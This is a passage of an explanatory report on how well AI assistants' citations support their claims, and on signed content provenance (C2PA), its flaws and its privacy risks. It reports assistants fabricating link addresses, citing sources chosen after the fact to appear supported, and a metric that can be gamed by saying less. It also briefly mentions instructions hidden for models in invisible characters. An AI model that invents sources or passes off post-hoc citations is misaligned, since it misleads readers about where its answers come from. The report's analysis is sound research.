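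The software must also decide which claims a link covers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If the assistant meant the link for the last sentence only, the earlier ones will look unsupported.

Software that checks citations can't always retrieve a page as it was when cited, because some sites block automated visitors and pages change. Xu and colleagues found that only 48% of claims in their climate category matched the cited pages, mainly because weather forecasts had changed by the time their software read them. They also skipped social media and video sites, which supplied 14% of the citations.

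A second model compares each claim with the cited text. Xu and colleagues used five labels. "Clear" and "vague" claims counted as supported. A claim was "omitted" if no cited page mentioned it, "incorrect" if a cited page contradicted it, and "ambiguous" if the cited pages conflicted. One AI Overview's description of the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon was "incorrect", for example, because its source explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

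The researchers then compare the judge's labels with human labels on a sample. Xu and colleagues' judge matched the human label on 98 of 100 claims. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used HallOumi, a smaller specialised model that agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements. When it disagreed, it was usually too strict. It rejected 16 of the 67 statements that people judged supported, and accepted 3 of the 33 that people rejected.

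These counts make it possible to correct the result. In the full study, HallOumi accepted 47.1% of cited statements. If the true share is *p*, then

$$\frac{51}{67}\,p+\frac{3}{33}\,(1-p)=0.471$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.567, the corrected figure that Agnoli and colleagues report. Because the correction depends on only 100 labelled statements, their 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 69%. A study can check thousands of statements and still have a wide margin of error if people have labelled only a few of them.

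### Links to pages that never existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems, mostly 2024 and 2025 models. Between 5% and 18% of the links were dead, depending on the system. The researchers classed a dead link as fabricated if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page from any date.

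By this measure, the systems fabricated between 3% and 13% of their links. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, and the highest was for Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report. Rao and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, but the true rates could be lower, because a real page that the archive never saved also counts as fabricated.

Checking whether a dead link ever worked helps to locate the fault. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research system had once worked, so the system probably found them in an out-of-date search index. None of the dead links from four other OpenAI models had an archived copy, which suggests that those models made up the addresses.

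Fabrication now looks less common. Amani and colleagues applied the same categories to donated chats and newer models, and classed only 1% to 2% of cited addresses as fabricated. At least 95% of cited addresses came from the assistants' search results. The questions differed from Rao and colleagues', so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but assistants now pass the first test more reliably than the others.

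### One claim in nine, or nearly half

Google's AI Overviews have produced very different results on the third test. Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending queries into Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. An Overview appeared for 7,583 of them, and the researchers checked 98,020 claims, of which 11.0% lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with each other on 1.4%.

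The software skipped social media posts and videos, which may have supported some of these claims. If they supported every unsupported claim that could have come from them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%, so the true rate for this test is probably between 5% and 11%. Unsupported claims also tend to cluster in the same Overviews, as factual errors do. With 13 claims per Overview, about 22% of Overviews would have no unsupported claims if each claim failed independently, but 42% had none. Differences in length explain part of that gap.

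Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of health claims, the highest rate of any category they tested. But Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and found support for only 47% of cited statements, or 57% after the correction. Of all statements, 21% made a factual claim with no citation.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder and that the judge was different. The questions can't explain much, because support was only 52% even for the simplest group, compared with 46% for the most complex. The strictness of the judge explains about ten points. Two differences in method probably account for much of the rest:

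- **What the judge compared.** Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page cited anywhere in the Overview, typically eight pages. Agnoli and colleagues compared a statement only with the pages cited for it. A correct claim with the wrong link passes the first comparison and fails the second.
- **How much each unit contained.** Agnoli and colleagues' statements averaged about 40 words, so many contained several facts. If 95% of single facts have support and failures are independent, a statement with four facts passes only 81% of the time.

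The 11% is the better estimate of how often an Overview makes a claim that none of its sources contains. The health study better reflects how often a reader who clicks the link beside a sentence will find the whole sentence confirmed, at least on medical questions.

When a claim lacks a supporting citation, the assistant may still have taken it from a real source rather than made it up. In Amani and colleagues' data, ChatGPT's claims from pages it had retrieved but not cited scored 3.33 out of 5 for factuality, almost the same as claims that matched a page cited elsewhere in the answer (3.35). To a reader, though, a claim from an uncited page looks the same as one with no source at all.

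### Research agents and deeper searches

Onweller and colleagues, who work at the accounting firm PwC, tested 14 models as research agents on 130 queries. They ran the first three tests in order, and the results for eight of the models show where citations fail:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
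| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links led to a working page about the right subject, but fewer than half of the pages supported the claim they were cited for. A reader who opened a few links might stop checking after seeing that the pages worked and were on topic. Newer models were not reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

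The researchers call the last column "Fact Check" and describe it as a measure of factual accuracy, but it measures only whether the cited page supports the claim. An unsupported claim may still be true. The rule that applies one citation to several sentences may also have lowered the scores.

They then limited how many times two of the models could use their tools, mostly to search and open pages:

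| Tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The share of supported claims fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude, while the shares of working links and relevant links stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues conclude that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. This is plausible, but a model that searches more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support. Under either explanation, a long list of sources does not show that a model cited them carefully. Frequent citation also did not predict accuracy in the news tests.

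### Where a research agent loses the source

Many research agents consist of several models with separate jobs. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the report. Each time one model passes text to another, a fact can become separated from its source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces where this happens in three leading open-source systems.

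For each sentence, their method compares what a model wrote with the input it received. The model may have stated something that was not in its input (a hallucination), used a statement that arrived without a citation, or dropped some or all of the citations needed to cover the sentence. If it made none of these mistakes, the method moves back to the model that supplied the text and repeats the comparison.

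In Nvidia's AI-Q, the researcher made mistakes in 71% of sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 31%. Yet the tracing method attributed 85% of the errors in finished reports to the orchestrator and only 15% to the researcher. This is partly because many of the researcher's notes never reach the report. The method also starts from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds, so an orchestrator's error can hide an earlier one in the same sentence. The 85% is therefore a better guide to where a fix would catch errors than to where they began.

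About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations. In the rest, the orchestrator had the information but lost track of its source. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations. It often attached an invented statistic to a real page. The third system, MS-Agent, sometimes cited its internal notes by number, which no reader could look up.

The study covered only 20 research tasks, and the automatic verdict matched the human one on 38 of 50 sentences. Still, the systems differ greatly, and better record-keeping could fix most of AI-Q's errors but would fix few of TrajectoryKit's.

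### Whether the assistant used the page

A cited page can fully support a claim without having influenced the answer. Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation by three conditions: the assistant retrieved the page, the page supports the statement, and the page had a causal effect on the statement. A model can answer from its training data that the capital of Germany is Berlin. If it then cites a retrieved page that agrees, the citation meets the first two conditions but fails the third, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. Systems that write the answer first and search for sources afterwards post-rationalize by design.

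A page chosen because it agrees with a claim is weak evidence for it, even if the page does support the claim. Suppose that each of the 43 or so pages that ChatGPT finds for a typical prompt has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of repeating a particular false claim, independently of the others. An assistant that started with the false claim would then find at least one page to cite for it 89% of the time. The reader would see the supporting page but wouldn't know how many others contradicted the claim.

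One way to test for post-rationalization is to alter the retrieved passages and see whether the model changes its citation. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated a test of this kind devised by Wallat and colleagues. A model with 7 billion parameters answered questions from five retrieved passages, with one citation per sentence. The researchers then copied four words from a sentence in its answer into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again.

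In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, and for 3% on a set with web pages. Wallat and colleagues had reported post-rationalization in up to 57% of citations, but they used a much larger model and didn't check what happens without planted words. That check can completely change the conclusion. In another version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Between 79% and 90% of the new answers cited that passage, but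 all the original answers had cited it too.

The test can miss unfaithful citations, so the 9% to 15% is not a full count. It catches a model that matches wording, but a model could use a more careful method to add citations after writing its answer and still pass. The planted words also give the passage a little apparent evidence, so a citation that moves does not prove that the original citation was unfaithful.

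A cruder test is to remove the whole cited page and generate the answer again. If the claim disappears, the model probably relied on the page. If the claim remains, it may have come from the model's training or from another passage.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three research agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited sources more faithfully overall than the original model, and the test was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. The reward for a correct answer does not depend on whether the agent accurately reports where the answer came from.

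These experiments used small open models because outsiders can't alter the pages that Google's or OpenAI's systems read. The evidence about commercial products is indirect. Agnoli and colleagues graded AI Overviews against physician-written criteria. Overviews with citations scored 39% for accuracy and completeness, and those without scored 40%. This is consistent with the model answering mostly from memory, though the researchers point out that other explanations also fit.

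### Remedies and how much they help

Dead links are the easiest problem to fix. Rao and colleagues released a short program that checks whether an address works and whether the archive has a copy. When three models could run it while writing, dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another 10% to 20% of addresses gave no clear result, mostly because sites blocked the check. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, ran the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had flagged. The program checks only that a page exists, so a model could pass by replacing a dead link with a live page that doesn't support the claim.

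**Showing the model more of each source** makes its citations more likely to support its claims. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested a model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The model wrote summaries with citations on 63 research questions, each taken from a recent paper. When it was given the first 400 characters of each source it found, an automatic judge rated 45% of its cited claims as supported. With 1,500 characters, about 250 words, this rose to 58%. A second automatic judge found a similar rise, from 44% to 61%.

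Most of the improvement came from lengthening the extracts from 400 to 800 characters. Every extract started at the beginning of the paper, so the longer ones may have helped partly because they reached the end of the abstract. However, WebCiteS, an earlier study that Chaganti cites, found that full pages produced worse citations than selected excerpts. Longer extracts are therefore not always better, but a line or two of preview gives a model too little information.

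This result is consistent with the decline that Onweller and colleagues found with deeper searches, because Chaganti gave the model more text from each source, while a deeper search mainly adds sources. Together the two studies suggest reading fewer pages more fully, but their models and tasks differed too much to confirm this.

**Quoting before writing** means that the model first copies out the relevant passages and then writes only from them. Hirsch and colleagues tried something similar in AI-Q by replacing the researcher's notes with word-for-word extracts from the pages, which had been the most reliable text in the system. On 50 queries, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, while report quality hardly changed. Simply telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations raised recall by the same amount, and precision to 91.0%. Each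 recall score had a standard error of three to four points, so the gains in recall could be partly chance.

**Checking afterwards** can raise support scores but leave summaries citing fewer of the relevant papers. In a separate test with shorter summaries, Chaganti had software remove claims that their sources didn't support. Support rose from 44% to 69%, but the share of the correct papers that the summaries cited fell from 39% to 27%. Rewriting the weak claims or giving them new citations had a similar effect. A company that judged its assistant on support alone could get a high score by letting it say less, and users would not know what was missing.

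Companies can also make it easier to check whether a source supports a claim. Onweller and colleagues note that Anthropic's citation feature for developers records which characters of the source document a claim is based on. A reader can then go straight to the passage instead of searching a long page for a sentence that may not be there.

### A false page can support a claim perfectly

All these measures compare an answer only with its sources, so they can't detect errors in the sources themselves. If the newspaper wrongly reports that the tram extension will cost 240 million, an assistant that repeats the figure and links to the article passes all four tests. An answer made up entirely of such claims would have a recall and precision of 1, as would an accurate summary of the Kalamazoo Beacon or of the blog post by the supposed hot-dog champion.

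Three studies support this. Xu and colleagues found that the reliability of an Overview's sources was largely unrelated to how well they supported its claims. In Chaganti's test, when the model saw 1,500 characters of each source, the sources supported 58% of its cited claims, whether they were the correct papers or whatever its search had found. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an Overview's citations supported it and its medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.01). For about 2,000 of their questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the Overviews made at least one such claim.

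Pushing an assistant to support every claim perfectly can discourage it from correcting its sources. For example, the assistant might know that the newspaper confused the cost of the extension with that of the whole network. If it gave the right figure beside the same link, a judge would mark the claim unsupported, so the assistant would score better by copying the mistake.

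## What signed provenance can and cannot prove

A page can support an assistant's claim and still come from an impostor. Anyone can copy a newspaper's logo onto another site, or repost one of its articles with the figures changed. If the newspaper signs its work digitally, software can detect both kinds of fraud.

The main standard for such signatures comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose leading members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its signed records are called Content Credentials. They work best for photographs and videos that people pass on unchanged. AI assistants usually rewrite what they read, and the original signature does not cover the rewritten version.

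### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing "approved" to "rejected" in an article changes about half of those bits. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second article with the same hash. A hash alone doesn't prevent fraud, because someone who alters the article can compute a new one.

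A digital signature ties the hash to a particular signer. The signer keeps one key secret for signing and publishes another that anyone can use for checking. A toy version of the RSA method shows how this works. Suppose an article's hash is 4, the newspaper's secret key is 7, and its public key consists of the numbers 3 and 33. The newspaper raises the hash to the power of 7, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 16, as its signature. A reader's software raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets the original hash back:

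$$4^7 \bmod 33 = 16,\qquad 16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$$

If someone alters the article and its hash changes to 9, the numbers no longer match, and making a new signature for 9 requires the secret key. Anyone could work out a key as small as 7, but real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long.

The software must also verify who owns the public key. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a key belongs to a named organisation. Another authority may vouch for the first, and so on, up to one the software already trusts. C2PA (2025) uses the same type of certificate that secures web connections.

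### A signed article, step by step

Suppose the local newspaper signs its report on the tram vote:

1. The newspaper's software collects statements about the article, which C2PA calls assertions. They might include the name of the editing program and whether anyone used AI.
2. The software computes a hash of the article and adds it to the assertions, which binds the record to that exact text.
3. The software signs the whole record, known as a manifest, and attaches a certificate. It can also ask an outside service for a signed timestamp.
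4. A reader's software computes the hash again from the text it received and compares the two. It then checks the signature and looks for the signer on C2PA's trust list.

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes between two good results. "Valid" means that the record and the article are intact, and "trusted" means that the signer is also on the trust list. Anyone can make a certificate, so an impostor could write the newspaper's name in one and still get "valid".

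Without the publisher's own signature, a C2PA record marked "trusted" may identify only the product that made it, not the newspaper. The IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, explains that under C2PA's current rules the main signature comes from an approved tool. The publisher adds a second signature with its own certificate, which software can check against the IPTC's list of verified news publishers.

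If all the checks succeed, the reader knows who signed the article and that nobody has changed the protected parts since. The article may still be wrong. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Microsoft researchers, points out that how much to believe signed content depends on how much one trusts the signer.

The operator of the Kalamazoo Beacon, the site that posed as a local paper to promote one candidate, could have signed every article. Readers can use signatures to detect imitations of an existing newspaper, but the Beacon's operator had invented a new one. Publishers must provide company information to join the IPTC's list, which might have deterred an operator who wanted to stay hidden. However, the IPTC confirms only that its members publish news and doesn't judge its quality or truth.

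An assistant that opens an article on the newspaper's own site can already verify which domain sent it from the certificate that secures the connection. A signature within the article helps most when the assistant gets the text from somewhere else, such as a news aggregator.

### When an assistant paraphrases the article

Suppose the signed article reports that the council approved the tram extension by 5 votes to 4, and that this will bring the total cost of the network to 240 million. An assistant could tell the resident, accurately, that the extension passed by one vote, or, wrongly, that the extension will cost 240 million. Neither sentence matches the article's hash, so both fail the signature check, which can show that the text has changed but not whether the meaning has.

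When an assistant cites a signed news article, a reader who follows the link can confirm that the newspaper published it, but still has to compare the article with the answer, as with any other citation. An assistant could put a badge beside signed sources, but readers might take the badge as a guarantee of the answer, especially since *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* found that labels on news images raised trust in the source.

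C2PA can sometimes recover the record of an image after someone has cropped or compressed it. A watermark hides an identifier in the pixels, and a fingerprint is an approximate code that stays similar when the picture changes slightly. Software can use either one to find a copy of the record in a database. Neither works well for paraphrased text. Young and colleagues note that all methods of watermarking text are vulnerable to paraphrasing, which is what an assistant does. A fingerprint might identify the article that an answer resembles, but the answer could still contradict the article, since "the council approved the extension" closely resembles "the council never approved the extension".

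### Signed quotations, signed answers and provenance tracing

**Signed quotations** would extend the guarantee to the quoted parts of the answer. A sentence quoted exactly from the article has a different hash from the whole article, so software would have to fetch the article, check its signature and then search it for the sentence. Developers could build this from existing tools, such as Anthropic's citation feature, which points to exact passages.

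Publishers could also use a Merkle tree to make single sentences checkable without the rest of the article. For an article of 64 sentences, the newspaper's software would hash each sentence, combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash remained, which the newspaper would sign. Since the number of hashes halves six times, from 64 to 1, a reader could check any sentence with six hashes besides the signed one. Merkle trees are decades old, but in July 2026 the IPTC's list of publicly available C2PA implementations included no assistant that displays verified quotations.

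This would catch altered wording, one of the problems journalists found when AI assistants quoted the broadcasters. It wouldn't catch quotations taken out of context. If the article says "Opponents claim the extension will cost 240 million", an assistant can quote the last six words exactly and leave out who said them. An assistant also can't quote an English article word for word to someone who reads only Hindi.

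**A signed answer with signed inputs** would keep the paraphrase and add a record of how the assistant produced it. C2PA manifests can already list "ingredients", the earlier items used to make a new one, each with its hash. An assistant could list the articles it read as ingredients and sign its answer. The company couldn't later deny that its assistant gave the answer, and an auditor could see which version of each article the assistant had read, even if the newspaper had since changed the page.

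The signature wouldn't show that the answer agreed with the articles, or that the assistant had used them. An assistant could answer from memory, then find five pages to list as sources, and the signature would still be valid. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft already attach C2PA records to AI-generated content, but the IPTC's list contains no assistant that signs its text answers together with their sources.

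**Provenance tracing** would follow the claim itself, whatever its wording. *Design Sketches* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a system that splits documents into single claims and traces each one back through its citations. Where a writer cites nothing, the system would estimate the claim's likely source. It would score every link in the chain for reliability and check for sources that cite each other in a circle. A reader could tap on the cost of the tram and see the council's budget, the newspaper's report and every article that repeated it. If five articles led back to one agency story, the reader would see that they were a single piece of evidence.

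Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier, but warns that errors could build up as one model's output becomes another's input. If the software traced each link correctly 90% of the time (an invented figure) and errors were independent, it would trace a five-link chain correctly only 59% of the time. The system would also be most useful once it covered a large share of what people read, so the first users would get little from it.

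A broader proposal, the "full epistemic stack", would record the evidence for each claim together with the objections to it. Separate applications would decide what to trust, so people with different standards could use the same records. Forethought's version calculates reliability scores centrally, which is more convenient but would bring back the disputes over who chooses the criteria for rating publishers. Both proposals are sketches. Neither relies on signatures, but signatures would help show that a document at the end of a chain is genuine.

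Tracing could affect assistants that don't fully support it. Forethought suggests treating an AI answer without sources as a weak source, which would give companies a reason to make their answers traceable.

### Signing plain text

Text copied from a web page is only a string of characters, without the room for extra data that a photograph's file has. C2PA therefore encodes the signed record in invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally adjust how the preceding character looks. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so they can encode the entire record. According to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the record survives copying and pasting. Version 2.4 of the standard also allows software to put the record in a web page's code, apart from the text.

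In January 2026, Constable and Hadley (*Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, 2026) raised the invisible characters with the committee that maintains Unicode, the standard for digital text. They asked for a discussion but made no recommendation.

A trial in WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites, showed one reason for concern. In March 2026 a developer who uses the name erik-sv submitted a pull request, a proposed change to the code, that would sign posts automatically on publication. The developer co-chairs C2PA's group on text and runs Encypher, which offers signing services.

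One reviewer ran the code through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which found that the program never checked the signature. The program reported a post as verified if the correct hash appeared anywhere in the record, so a forger could have passed without a key. The developer later added a signature check.

The same reviewer then noticed that WordPress's other AI features had started using about 90,000 input tokens per request, up from about 800. Tokens are the units of text that models process and companies charge for, and the invisible characters caused the increase. The developer responded by storing the signed text separately and inserting it only when WordPress displays the page.

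That fixed the problem inside WordPress, but an assistant that reads the public page could still receive the invisible characters. If it deletes them to save money, it also deletes the signature. It may also delete them for security, because attackers can use invisible characters to hide instructions for a model. A safer design would check the signature first, then remove the invisible characters before giving the text to the model.

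In May 2026 the WordPress maintainers moved the proposal to an unspecified "Future Release". In October they released a more modest update to the WordPress AI plugin, which now detects C2PA records in uploaded images but doesn't verify the signatures or sign anything itself (*What's new in AI 1.5.0 (29 OCTOBER 2026)?*, 2026). Publishers who want to sign articles on WordPress can use other companies' products, such as *TIP Protocol*, which signs whole articles under its own system instead of C2PA's.

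### Few publishers sign, and no known assistant checks

Some broadcasters already sign their work. France Télévisions signs its daily news video. The IPTC reported from a meeting in Tokyo in October 2026 that Ukraine's public broadcaster signs its journalism and that a Japanese broadcaster had used C2PA for a year.

Few photographs on news sites carry signed provenance. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) samples these photographs every month, and in November only about 40 of 7,350 images (0.54%) from 477 sites in 122 countries had a C2PA record.

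IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) gives more detail for July, when 15 of 6,845 images had a record. OpenAI had signed six, presumably AI-generated illustrations. Four came from the IPTC's own site, and Adobe and Canva, which make design software, had signed the rest. With so few images the ranking could easily change, but in that sample a record was more likely to come from an AI company than from a newspaper. Two of the 15 failed the check. One had an expired certificate, and someone had changed the other after signing, probably by compressing it for the web.

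The IPTC's July 2026 list of implementations includes no assistant that checks signatures when it selects sources. In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) expects that online platforms may soon give priority to content with a verified origin. An assistant has little reason to do so yet, because if it accepted only signed material, it would have almost nothing to read. Publishers have little reason to sign their content if no assistant checks the signatures.

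### Security flaws in the standard

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) presents the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols, using software to search mathematical descriptions of the protocols for possible attacks. It also reports tests of real products. The paper concludes that C2PA doesn't yet achieve its own security goals and that people shouldn't rely on it for journalism or legal evidence.

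Stolen or misused keys are the most serious problem. The issuer can revoke a misused key's certificate, but that helps only if software checks for revocations, which C2PA makes optional. In one demonstration, Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image as if it were a photograph. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the image's signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

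C2PA left checking whether a certificate has been revoked optional to protect privacy. The only method it allows is to ask an online service about a particular certificate, which can reveal what someone is verifying. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend letting software download a list of all revoked certificates instead, so that no one learns which one the user is checking.

They also found that an attacker can replace the timestamp. The timestamp service signs the newspaper's signature, but nothing in the signed record refers back to the timestamp. The attacker can therefore substitute a new one without invalidating the newspaper's signature, perhaps to make a picture from last month's protest look newly signed.

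Timestamps matter for old articles too, because certificates expire. Under C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, software can check a signature indefinitely if it has a trusted timestamp, which proves the signer's certificate was still valid at the time of signing. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's C2PA trial passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

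Some parts of a file may have no protection. C2PA lets software exclude certain data from the hash so that people can remove it later, for example to hide where they took a photograph. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone put the location in this excluded part. The researchers changed the location, and a checking tool displayed the false one without a warning.

C2PA certifies products to prevent such failures. By May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and C2PA describes a pass as an independent signal that a product implements the standard correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues dispute this, having found that certification relies largely on companies' own reports and that no one examines the product or its source code. This would explain how two certified tools could give different results for the same image.

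C2PA's news announcements up to the end of July 2026 contain no reply to the study. The IPTC came closest to replying that month, when it wrote that C2PA had fixed problems in early versions, for example by requiring secure timestamps, and that several governments' security agencies had reviewed the underlying technology. This only partly answers the criticism. The researchers agree that the cryptography is sound but object to how C2PA combined the parts. Requiring a timestamp also doesn't prevent someone from replacing it. The researchers acknowledge that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggestions, but they say that version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

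The researchers demonstrated these flaws on images, but signed articles use the same certificates and timestamps, so at least the problems with revocation, timestamps and expiry probably affect articles too.

### Valid signatures on misleading records

An attacker may not need a flaw to give an image a false provenance record that passes verification. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images with AI, added an invisible watermark marking them as AI-made, and signed them with C2PA records describing them as edited in an ordinary photo program. Both checks succeeded, even though the watermark and the record contradicted each other.

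The researchers did this by leaving out one field, the source type, which identifies AI-generated media. C2PA's implementation guidance requires that field for newly created content, but the false records described the images as "edited" instead of "created". The researchers also signed the images with a certificate they had made themselves, so a tool that used C2PA's trust list would have labeled them "valid" but not "trusted".

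Nemecek and colleagues then wrote a program that compared the record with the watermark. It correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including versions the researchers had cropped, compressed or altered as a screenshot would. The program required 192 of the watermark's 256 bits to match. A random image would match about 128, so false alarms are extremely unlikely. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers knew which watermark to look for and didn't try to remove it. This second check doesn't work for text because paraphrasing can destroy a text watermark.

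Attackers can also make genuine material look fake, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack. For example, someone could use an AI tool to retouch an unimportant corner of a real photograph so that a platform labels the entire picture as AI-edited. The Microsoft researchers recommend showing which part of the image changed and displaying only results that software can verify with high confidence. A record from an offline camera meets their standard only if the camera has secure hardware to protect its key. This is a significant concession because Microsoft helped found C2PA.

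### Large publishers and vulnerable authors

According to the IPTC, a publisher's signing certificate costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars a year, and adding signing to a newsroom's systems costs more. A national broadcaster can easily afford this, but two people running a local site might not think it worthwhile.

In a cheaper option from the WordPress discussion, WordPress would sign on behalf of every site that uses it. But the signature would confirm only that someone had published the article through WordPress. The option that small publishers can afford gives readers the least information, because an honest local paper and a site like the Beacon would get the same signature.

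The cost becomes a bigger problem if readers or assistants start to distrust unsigned work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a missing record as no evidence either way, because screenshots and most uploads remove provenance records. LinkedIn, for instance, displays C2PA information beside an image but strips the record from the copy it shows. Yet C2PA advises caution with content that lacks a valid record, and the IPTC hopes a missing record will one day be enough to suggest that content may be untrustworthy.

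How much a missing signature should count depends on who signs. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the sites an assistant finds are reliable. If 1% of reliable sites and no unreliable ones sign, an unsigned site still has a 79.8% chance of being reliable. Now suppose that 90% of reliable sites and 10% of unreliable ones sign. The odds that an unsigned site is reliable are then

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2}\times\frac{1-0.9}{1-0.1}\approx 0.44,$$

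a probability of about 31%. The reasoning is correct on average, but it would harm every honest paper that couldn't afford to sign. Meanwhile, an unreliable site that did sign would appear to have a 97% chance of being reliable.

Some authors can afford to sign but would put themselves in danger by doing so. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* describes a scenario from *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, a report by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video. A filmmaker installs editing software and enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and she has never opened the advanced settings where she could turn this off.

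Leaving out the author's name doesn't guarantee anonymity. McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, compared the security study with an academic paper in which Jacobo Castellanos, the WITNESS report's main author, develops its findings in more technical detail. Even when a device used a new certificate for every photo, details such as software versions and the order of edits could link the photos. People who check records also leave traces. Websites that verify uploaded files receive the whole file and the user's IP address, and even a tool on the user's computer contacted a server once a minute during a session. An investigator could therefore reveal an interest in a leaked video just by checking it.

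McCollum points out that the certificate expiry that makes C2PA unreliable as an archive may also make it less useful for long-term surveillance. But a name recorded in the file stays there after the certificate expires, so expiry does little to protect the person named.

The IPTC recommends that news organisations remove all existing provenance records before publication and add a new one containing only what the organisation is willing to vouch for. The new record carries the organisation's signature alongside the signing tool's. A photographer can prove her identity to an editor in private, and the public sees the newspaper's name instead of hers. This protects sources much as newspapers always have, but only if a newspaper is willing to sign for them. A blogger who reports on an authoritarian government without a newsroom's support must still choose between a signature that could identify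 them and an unsigned post that an AI assistant may have learned to distrust.

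## Giving assistants and agents a track record

A valid signature shows who published an article but not how often that publisher has been right. People judge reliability by past conduct, which reputation systems turn into a score, as eBay does with buyers' ratings of sellers. Goldman suspected that a track record might be a layperson's best evidence about an expert, and a popular assistant produces more than enough answers to build one. But someone has to check the answers, and anyone who profits from the score has a reason to fake it.

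### From past conduct to a score

The obvious score is the share of good outcomes, but it gives a perfect 100% to a newcomer with a single success. The beta reputation formula is more cautious. For an agent with *r* good and *s* bad outcomes, the score is

$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

This treats every agent as if it had started with one good outcome and one bad one. It is also the best estimate of the agent's true success rate, assuming every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. An agent with no record scores 0.5. An agent with 9 good outcomes and 1 bad one scores 10/12, or 0.83. An agent with 90 good and 10 bad scores 91/102, or 0.89, although both succeeded 90% of the time.

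The score alone doesn't show how uncertain it is. The range that contains the true rate with 95% probability is 39 percentage points wide after 10 outcomes and 12 points wide after 100.

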